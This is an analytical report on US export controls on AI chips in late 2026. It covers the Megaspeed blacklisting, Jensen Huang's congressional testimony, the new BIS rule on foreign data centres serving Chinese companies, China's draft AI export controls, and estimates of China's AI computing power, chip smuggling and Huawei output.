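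On 23 November the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, together with six companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything covered by the EAR, and officials will presume denial. A Commerce official said that all six had some link to Megaspeed, according to the Reuters report *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Straits Times, 2026). One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and says it will use every legal means to protect its reputation.

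To list the companies, officials only had to find a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Officials did not identify any chips that had reached an unauthorised user, so the listing does not show that Megaspeed diverted chips. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls.

The number of chips involved is also unclear. The Information reports that Alice Huang's ties to Jensen Huang made possible more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. But "sales to China" can describe different kinds of transaction. If Megaspeed sent chips to the mainland without a licence, that was illegal diversion. If it kept them in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese companies, it generally needed no licence before 19 November 2026. If its ultimate parent was based in China, its suppliers had needed licences since 2023, even for chips that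 never left Singapore.

CNA's *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) describes Alice Huang as Megaspeed's controlling shareholder. Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025. American authorities reportedly suspect her of spying for China, and China calls the accusation "groundless".

The government took seventeen months to blacklist Megaspeed, which Nvidia had already stopped supplying. An Entity List entry would have covered every supplier of American technology, whereas Nvidia's own list bound only Nvidia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly about the delay. The Commerce Department had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, and Reuters reported in June 2026 that it had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. It is not known whether Megaspeed's listing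 was delayed for the same reason. Democrats in Congress are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department's inquiry.

### Jensen Huang's resignation and testimony

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the second week of November, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Nvidia's board brought him back on 23 November, hours before the Commerce Department posted the blacklisting. He later told senators that President Trump had called him twice while he was out of office, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have administration officials reassure the board about his return.

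On 1 December members of two House committees questioned Huang in private for more than eleven hours. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of one committee, accused him of "willful blindness" about national security. In remarks prepared for a Senate hearing two days later, Huang conceded that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics (de Guzman, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Senators in Televised Hearing*).

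At the Senate hearing Huang acknowledged that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. His admission is significant because Nvidia knows its customers better than any outsider does, but he was speaking about smuggling in general and did not establish anything about Megaspeed. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, add that the Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

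Senators were also worried about chips that had not been smuggled. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The new rule had been in force for two weeks when he spoke.

### The threshold in chips

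The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule but announced that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say this about their own regulations, and it suggests that officials elsewhere in the government had lost patience with the Commerce Department. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence" because an executive order requires the term.

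The main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer AI chips, or computers containing them, if the party knows that they will go into a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in China (including Hong Kong), Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The data centre can be in any foreign country, including a close ally. The requirement also covers related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

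An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824, or about 758 H100s. Faster chips reach it sooner:

| Chip | TPP | Most chips a data centre can rent to these companies without crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | 758 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 333 |

At eight chips to a server, 758 H100s fill about 95 servers. At 40 per cent of their theoretical 16-bit speed, the chips would take almost thirteen months to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶, the threshold in the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. So a Chinese company could still rent enough chips at one site to adapt an existing model or run experiments, but it would struggle to train a leading model there.

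The threshold applies to a data centre's Chinese customers as a group. If ten Shenzhen start-ups each rent 80 H100s from the same data centre in Norway, they rent 800 in total, and the operator needs a licence for more chips even though none of the start-ups is large. BIS did not say that the threshold would rise over time. If it stays the same, each new generation of chips will reduce the number that a data centre can rent out, as happened with the fixed limit of 2022.

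Recent large rental contracts far exceed the threshold. The 15,000 B200s that Tencent agreed to rent from a Japanese provider total 540 million TPP, or 45 times the threshold.

Such a provider could still get a licence, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications case by case. BIS presumes denial when a Chinese company wants to buy Blackwell chips for its own data centre abroad, so on paper Tencent still has a better chance of renting B200s in Japan than of owning them there. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of the ban on selling to Chinese-owned companies abroad, but it did not apply the ban's strict review policy to it. How much this difference matters will depend on how officials handle the first applications.

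### Linked data centres

BIS counts "linked data centres" as one to stop operators from avoiding the limit on single sites by dividing a Chinese customer's chips between two buildings. Morrison Foerster explain that these are sites connected so closely that they work as one facility, pooling their computers, passing work to one another and keeping copies of the same data. The links can be purely digital.

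Earlier supercomputer rules took less account of networks. The 2006 formula excluded ordinary office networks, and the 2022 definition excluded computers linked over long distances by the internet. Under section 744.24, a company that moves jobs between data halls in Johor and Jakarta may have to count the Chinese customers in both together.

If the sites are not linked, each apparently gets its own allowance. A Beijing company could then rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,000 in all, without any operator exceeding the limit, and the operators may not know about one another. This arrangement works poorly for training a large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results. It works much better for running a finished model, since each site can keep its own copy and answer its own users. So although BIS wants to restrict both training and running, the rule probably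 restricts training more.

Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. They regard the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key subjects for public comment. BIS issued the regulation as an interim final rule, which took effect before the public could comment. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

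### Chips that have already arrived

The rule also covers changes of use. When a data centre that used to serve local banks takes on a large Chinese customer, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. This applies even if the current owner bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. BIS took this approach in its May 2025 guidance, but only for models meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under the new rule, the location of the customer's headquarters and the amount of computing power are enough to require a licence.

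The rule also covers chips built into other products. For example, a French firm might sell a data centre module worth $10 million that contains $2 million of American AI chips. Under the usual de minimis rule, the firm could sell the module to most countries without regard to the EAR. Section 744.24 sets no minimum share of American content, so the firm needs a licence if it knows that the module will serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

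Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold presented a harder legal problem. They might need no new chips, and they were using their existing chips as before, so BIS had no obvious export or transfer to license. The rule gives them 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

This wording leaves the penalty vague. An operator that plans to expand would suffer badly if it couldn't buy more American chips, but one with a full building and a five-year contract may keep its customer, since AI chips can usually run for years with little help from the manufacturer. BIS could still put such an operator on the Entity List, which would cut it off from spare parts and replacements.

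The rule also contains statements about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". Wiley, another law firm, states flatly in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that export controls did not previously bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries that could not receive the chips themselves. The history mostly supports Wiley's position, since BIS kept to its 2009 view for years and in 2023 only asked for comments on rentals. The dispute could matter a great deal to operators, who may face penalties if BIS can show that some of their past rentals were unlawful. If the rentals were lawful, operators have to worry only about future purchases.

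### An exception for recommender systems

The rule requires no licence for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show each person. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could be valuable to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which run large services of this kind.

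The exception is also the hardest part of the rule to check. An operator can mostly learn who its customers are and how many chips they use from contracts and invoices, which is enough for the rest of the rule, but the exception also requires it to know what the customer is calculating. A cluster that ranks videos during the day can train a language model at night, and cloud providers generally say that they do not look at what their customers run. The American experts who studied the Soviet travel agency's reservation system in 1974 had the same worry about its second processor, although they could have put inspectors in the room with it.

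BIS could have limited the exception to slower chips or smaller numbers of them, though either limit would have made it less useful to the retailers it was meant for. Without such limits, much will depend on how closely officials expect operators to investigate customers who claim the exception. Operators already have to perform "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership by people or companies from the embargoed countries. These checks should expose some shell companies, but operators can't learn about the software from ownership records.

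### Five more countries

The same rule requires a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. This requirement applies even if no Chinese customer is involved, and regardless of what the seller knows. If a Thai hospital orders a single server with eight H100s, the seller needs a licence unless an exception applies. The unenforced Diffusion Rule would have let the hospital buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

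BIS chose the five because it saw an unacceptable risk that chips sent there would go elsewhere. The requirement therefore addresses the smuggling that Huang acknowledged, while section 744.24 addresses renting. The requirement gives officials a chance to examine a buyer like Megaspeed before the chips leave. But it helps only if they can tell a front company from a real one from an application, and in Megaspeed's case it took an inspection and years of investigation to reach even a finding of risk.

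Companies with American headquarters, and their subsidiaries, are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one and wait. The American company must still comply with section 744.24, which applies to foreign data centres whoever owns them. There is a reasonable security argument for the exemption, because American courts and regulators can reach American companies more easily. The exemption also gives those companies a commercial advantage, like the one the British computer maker ICL complained about in 1984.

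The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion. Possible consequences include restrictions on those countries' exports to the United States, a lower standing in the export control system, and bans on particular companies. The United States wrote this rule itself, whereas CoCom's members agreed on their lists together and enforced them under their own laws.

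### What the rule leaves alone

News reports have made the rule sound broader or narrower than it is. The rule depends on where a data centre's customers are headquartered, so the data centre itself could be in Norway, but CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) summarises it as a restriction on sales to data centres in arms-embargoed countries. The licence requirement still applies to the shipment or transfer of a chip, and remote access matters only as the purpose of that shipment or transfer. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, therefore overstates the rule when it describes it as treating remote access as an export.

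The 2009 opinion therefore partly survives. BIS has not withdrawn its view that renting out computing power is not in itself an export, but it has made supplying or repurposing the chips without permission unlawful in many cases.

A Chinese company can still rent 10,000 B200s in Virginia, because an American data centre that buys its chips in the United States exports nothing. It can also rent 300 in Japan, and presumably any number of foreign chips that contain no American technology, if it finds a provider that has them. To regulate the rental itself, BIS would probably need the new powers in the Remote Access Security Act, which the Senate has not passed.

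Relying on the chip also has the advantage of letting BIS reach foreign cloud companies. They need Nvidia's products, but the 2024 proposal on identifying customers would not have covered most of them.

### The first three weeks

Trade slowed almost at once. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. That is roughly ten times the value of Tencent's Japanese contract. Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, and banks put related loans on hold. Some shipments already on their way on 19 November can still go ahead if they arrive by 21 December.

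These are early figures from one firm, and they do not separate lost sales from delayed ones. Exporters had almost no warning, and many would have stopped shipping for a few weeks while their lawyers read the text, even if they expected to get licences later. The banks' hesitation may be better evidence of the rule's lasting effect. Lenders want to know that a data centre will have tenants for years, and operators in the region had leased much of their capacity to Chinese companies for five to seven years. If those tenants need a licence that officials can refuse, the loans are riskier.

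SemiAnalysis expects Chinese AI companies to train more of their models at home and run them in data centres abroad. This fits the threshold, since a company can run a model across many small sites. If that happens, the rule's effect on Chinese AI will depend on how many good chips the companies can get inside China for training.

The rule was popular with members of Congress who had wanted tougher controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years.

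Asian governments have been more guarded. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said after the blacklisting that his government was still investigating Megaspeed and talking to American officials. He did not want companies to use Singapore "as a conduit" around American controls. Singapore has good reason to cooperate, because it is on the list of five and its companies now depend on American officials for every large order. In South Korea, the main worry is that Korean companies could lose orders because of the rule's changes for foundries and packaging firms.

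### China's draft controls on AI technology

A month before the American rule, China proposed its own controls on AI exports. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft of 16 October lists 23 technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. Exporters would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface (which lets one company's software send requests to another's).

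Suppose a company in Hangzhou has a restricted model and wants customers in Malaysia. It needs a Chinese licence to install the model on servers in Kuala Lumpur, but not to keep it in Hangzhou and answer questions that Malaysians send there. BIS took a very similar position on cloud services and online software in 2009 and 2014, when it regulated what crossed the border but not remote use.

The two governments now treat remote use differently largely because they are protecting different things. China's draft is meant to protect know-how. A foreigner who obtains the model itself can copy, study and keep it, while one who types questions into an app gets only answers and pays for them, so an exemption for remote access weakens China's policy fairly little. BIS is trying to limit computing power, and a customer who rents a chip gets nearly everything that makes the chip worth restricting, so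 exempting remote access left a large gap in the American policy.

China's controls would also be looser in other ways. They would exempt technology already made public in open-source releases or scientific papers, and simplify the procedure for open-source exports. These provisions matter because many leading Chinese models are free to download. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026).

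If Beijing adopts the draft, some Chinese companies will need permission from both governments. The Hangzhou company would need a Chinese licence to put its restricted model in a Malaysian data centre. The data centre's operator would need an American licence for the chips if its Chinese customers together used more than the equivalent of 758 H100s. Serving Malaysians from Hangzhou would avoid both requirements but use up computing power inside China, where good chips are scarcest.

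## What the controls did to the computing power of their targets

The Soviet Union and China both trailed the United States in computing while American export controls applied to them. How much the controls contributed to this gap depends on what each country would have made or bought without them. Nobody can observe that, so most studies measure the size of the gap instead.

### The Soviet lag

In 1978 the Pentagon estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The estimate doesn't establish how much of that lead was due to the controls, which could have been most of it or only a few months. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the CIA disclosed soon afterwards that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in using integrated circuits in weapons. That suggests better enforcement would have slowed them, but doesn't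 show by how much.

The main rival explanation is that Soviet industry developed civilian technology badly and wasted much of what it imported. Separating this from the effect of the embargo would require a similar economy that faced no embargo. The closest case is China in the 1990s, which could buy a good deal of foreign chipmaking equipment and had closed most of its gap in chip manufacturing by 2001. But China was also reforming its economy, so the comparison can't show how much of its progress came from access to technology and how much from a better ability to use it.

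### China's stock of AI computing power

Researchers usually measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's top speed, usually in 8-bit arithmetic, by that of Nvidia's H100. In early 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that Chinese companies had the use of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million:

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | Range |
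|---|---|---|
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Rented over a network | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. The rental figure is the least reliable, because it takes the total for known data centres, such as one in Malaysia that serves ByteDance, and multiplies it to allow for undiscovered ones.

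ChinaTalk published a second estimate, which worked backwards from the computing power that China's AI companies seem to need and also came to 2.8 million. Its author called this method less precise and warned that both figures could be wrong in ways that cancel out. A reader pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, which is fairly close to the 1.8 million inside China in the first estimate, but only half as many if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

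Measuring in H100-equivalents can understate China's computing power. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although the H20 may be better than the H100 at running trained models.

Comparisons of China's AI computing power with that of the United States vary because some count chips by location and others by owner. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, uses customs and production records to locate chips. It finds that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China made itself. The gap is wider when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI put Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, and falling, excluding smuggled chips. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*,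 projected that China would own less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the United States in 2026.

American companies have also spent far more on data centres, so a falling share does not prove that the controls work. Better evidence comes from Chinese companies that want chips and cannot get them. According to *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), the AI developers DeepSeek and Moonshot can now afford more computing power than they can get. This is partly because Beijing refuses to admit most of the licensed H200s, but Washington still forbids the Blackwell chips that these companies would prefer.

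### Chips and memory made in China

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it produced 800,000 in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Its best one in 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4 per cent as much computing power, or 6 per cent at the high end of the estimate.

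Epoch AI reached the figure of 1.5 million by working out how much memory Huawei could get:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled by the end of 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

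The split is partly guesswork, but the total matches what Huawei reportedly expects to ship. If the split is about right, a third of Huawei's chips in 2026 depend on foreign memory.

An earlier forecast by the Council on Foreign Relations had much the same result. The council assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, and still found that Huawei's computing power would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent. It called these assumptions very aggressive because 800,000 was double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made that many, so outside forecasters had underestimated its output.

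Much of that performance came from foreign parts. SemiAnalysis writes that Huawei would have produced much less in 2024 and 2025 without a stock of TSMC-made processor dies. The 910C, which contained many of these dies, accounts for more than half of the computing power that ChinaTalk lists as Chinese-made.

As the stock ran out, HBM became the main limit. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reported that in October 2026 CXMT was preparing to make HBM3E, a recent type, although only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips worked, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

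The shortage has raised prices. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the price of a 950DT card by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than $37,000. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000. At that price, Nvidia's B300 gave about 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as the Huawei card, and at the new price it gives more than six times as much. But a Chinese company cannot legally buy a B300 at the list price, so it may still find the Huawei card worth buying.

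The controls on chipmaking equipment also limit the processors that China can make. SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly that lead until 2030, mainly because China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

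The estimate combines two methods. For the first, the researchers added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling raised the total to 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each might sell, and got 700,000.

The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. The researchers assumed that about a quarter is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nearly two-fifths of the alleged total comes from about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* The researchers allowed for the possibility that none of these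 chips went to China, but the case that they did is weaker than it looked in April.

Earlier estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, put the number for 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range of about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method, so the three estimates are not independent.

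Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) give a much larger figure in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*. They say SemiAnalysis's data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, not counting models that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. They give no dates or number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts the figure into a number of chips at one kilowatt each.

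The largest criminal case allows a rough comparison between SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.5 gigawatts and Epoch AI's estimate. Grunewald estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers in that case would need more than 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI counts them as about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, 1.5 gigawatts is roughly 1.2 million chips, or 2.1 million H100-equivalents, worth about $37 billion. That is three times Epoch AI's middle estimate and above the top of its range, although SemiAnalysis's estimate covers most of an additional year.

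In a second article, *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) offer trade statistics as public evidence. Servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests they were AI servers. They put the suspicious trade at about $11 billion for the year, but concede that the customs category includes ordinary servers. Licensed H200s probably account for little of that trade. Grunewald thinks about 40,000 of these chips have reached the mainland, enough for 5,000 servers worth around $2 billion.

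Spending all $11 billion on smuggled AI servers would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 for earlier years gives about 1.3 million, well short of 2.1 million. SemiAnalysis says the largest flow is re-exports from the United States and that it has private sources. Its figure may therefore be right, but outsiders cannot check it.

Epoch AI found a similar but smaller discrepancy for earlier years. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

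Prosecutors have shown much less in court. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro in the $2.5 billion case. In the indictment they state that $510 million of servers reached China and imply that at least half of the total did. A plea deal in another case covers 1,776 chips. In Singapore the chief executive of the cloud company Aperia, whom prosecutors accuse of running a smuggling operation, has pleaded not guilty. By contrast, Grunewald reports that two people who know Alice Huang say she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China, which would be half of all the chips in Epoch AI's estimate.

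CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* says that smuggling "significantly undermines" the controls. According to Epoch AI's figures, smuggling has increased China's computing power by about half, which supports that judgement, but China still has far less than the United States.

### Why Chinese models are only months behind

In late 2026 the best Chinese AI models were some months behind the leading American ones, a much smaller gap than the difference in hardware might suggest. This is partly because the leading developers' computing power grows over time. If they quadruple the amount they use for training every year, a company with a quarter of their hardware could match any of their models about a year later, even if its methods were no better.

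Chinese developers have also found ways to use less computing power. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that the shortage of chips probably prompted many of these methods. But the developers published much of this work, so American companies can use it too. The methods help explain how China builds good models with few chips, but they don't explain as well why American companies, which have more chips, are not further ahead.

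Distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, can explain that more easily. The American company pays for the original research, and its competitor learns from the results. Chip controls do little to stop this. However, a company that relied on distillation alone would always be following someone else's model and would still need chips for training.

Most of those chips have been American. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese firms, reports in *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* that only two of 22 notable Chinese models had been trained on Chinese chips by 2025. Some of the American chips were legal imports, such as the H800s that DeepSeek used. But Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power, and ChinaTalk's figures imply slightly more than half. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, Moonshot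 rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, but Moonshot disputes the documents.

ChinaTalk doubted that rented chips were much use for large training runs, because signals take time to travel between China and a foreign data centre. A reader objected with good reason, since the chips exchange results mainly with one another inside the data centre. INF Tech was already training models on rented chips in Indonesia.

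Better enforcement should widen the gap if Chinese developers keep up mainly by using smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, but stricter chip controls will achieve less if they keep up mainly through better methods or distillation. The record of which chips trained the models suggests that American hardware has been necessary so far, but not that it has been sufficient.

The quality of the best model is also an incomplete measure, because companies need many more chips to serve customers. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A shortage of chips may be one reason, and the fact that many Chinese models are free to download may be another.

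### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Hugging Face also observes that American controls coincided with faster chip production in China. Sales forecasts seem to support a connection. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expects Chinese products to take nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

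Market share is a misleading measure of an industry's progress because it rises when imports fall. If a country buys 90 foreign chips and 10 of its own, and then loses all but one of the foreign chips, its industry's share rises from 10 per cent to 91 per cent even though the industry makes no more chips than before. Some of the fall in China's imports was also Beijing's choice.

China would have built AI chips even without the controls. In 2014 it set up a national fund to invest in its chip industry, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, before the United States put the company on the Entity List. Without the controls, Huawei could have kept using TSMC's best processes and Korean memory, so its chips would almost certainly be faster and it could probably make more of them. But fewer Chinese companies would have had a reason to buy them instead of Nvidia's.

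In 2026 the loss of supply seems to matter more than the gain in demand. Huawei can raise prices by 20 to 50 per cent in two months because it cannot make enough chips for its existing customers. More customers mostly increase its profits, at least until it can get more memory. Epoch AI also notes that the equipment controls make large-scale production more expensive, and that Chinese developers still prefer Western chips because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable.

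The claim is more convincing for memory and chipmaking equipment. If Huawei could buy HBM freely from Samsung, it would have little reason to wait for a Chinese supplier whose chips mostly fail. The controls have probably led China to make its own HBM sooner than it otherwise would, while reducing the number of AI chips it can make until then.

Huawei may not catch up with Nvidia soon, even if it relies on Chinese memory. In that case, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But it expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte by then, up from nearly three times. Together, these advantages would leave Huawei producing only about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. The forecast could underestimate Huawei's output, as forecasts for 2025 did.

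### Costs to American companies

Chinese customers imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025, according to Epoch AI. This gives a rough idea of the business Nvidia lost, though Beijing might have restricted the H20 anyway. By comparison, Nvidia's data centre revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026 was $107.6 billion, about six times as much. The toolmakers' losses are harder to identify because their sales to China rose by two-thirds between 2022 and 2024.

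Patel and colleagues argue that limits on renting will also hurt American companies, because American start-ups use Chinese open models and research, and Nvidia and AMD employ engineers in China who improve their software. The article does not quantify these benefits. The November 2026 rule affects server makers more immediately. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they cannot deliver servers already on order.

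### The government's ability to catch violations

American officials often depend on the seller to find out where chips have gone. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia counted the chips. Jensen Huang says the company "counted every one", but Nvidia has not said how many it found on its later visits. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

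Officials can also be slow to act on warning signs. The Bureau of Industry and Security put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the suspected front company long before prosecutors made the allegations public. Grunewald reports that the company was in Bangkok and that its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, when all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. In most of the known cases, he writes, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for. An official could notice that from the order and a few facts about the buyer, without inspecting a data centre.

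Rented computing power is harder to track. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would say. ChinaTalk recommends requiring providers to identify their customers, as the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024.
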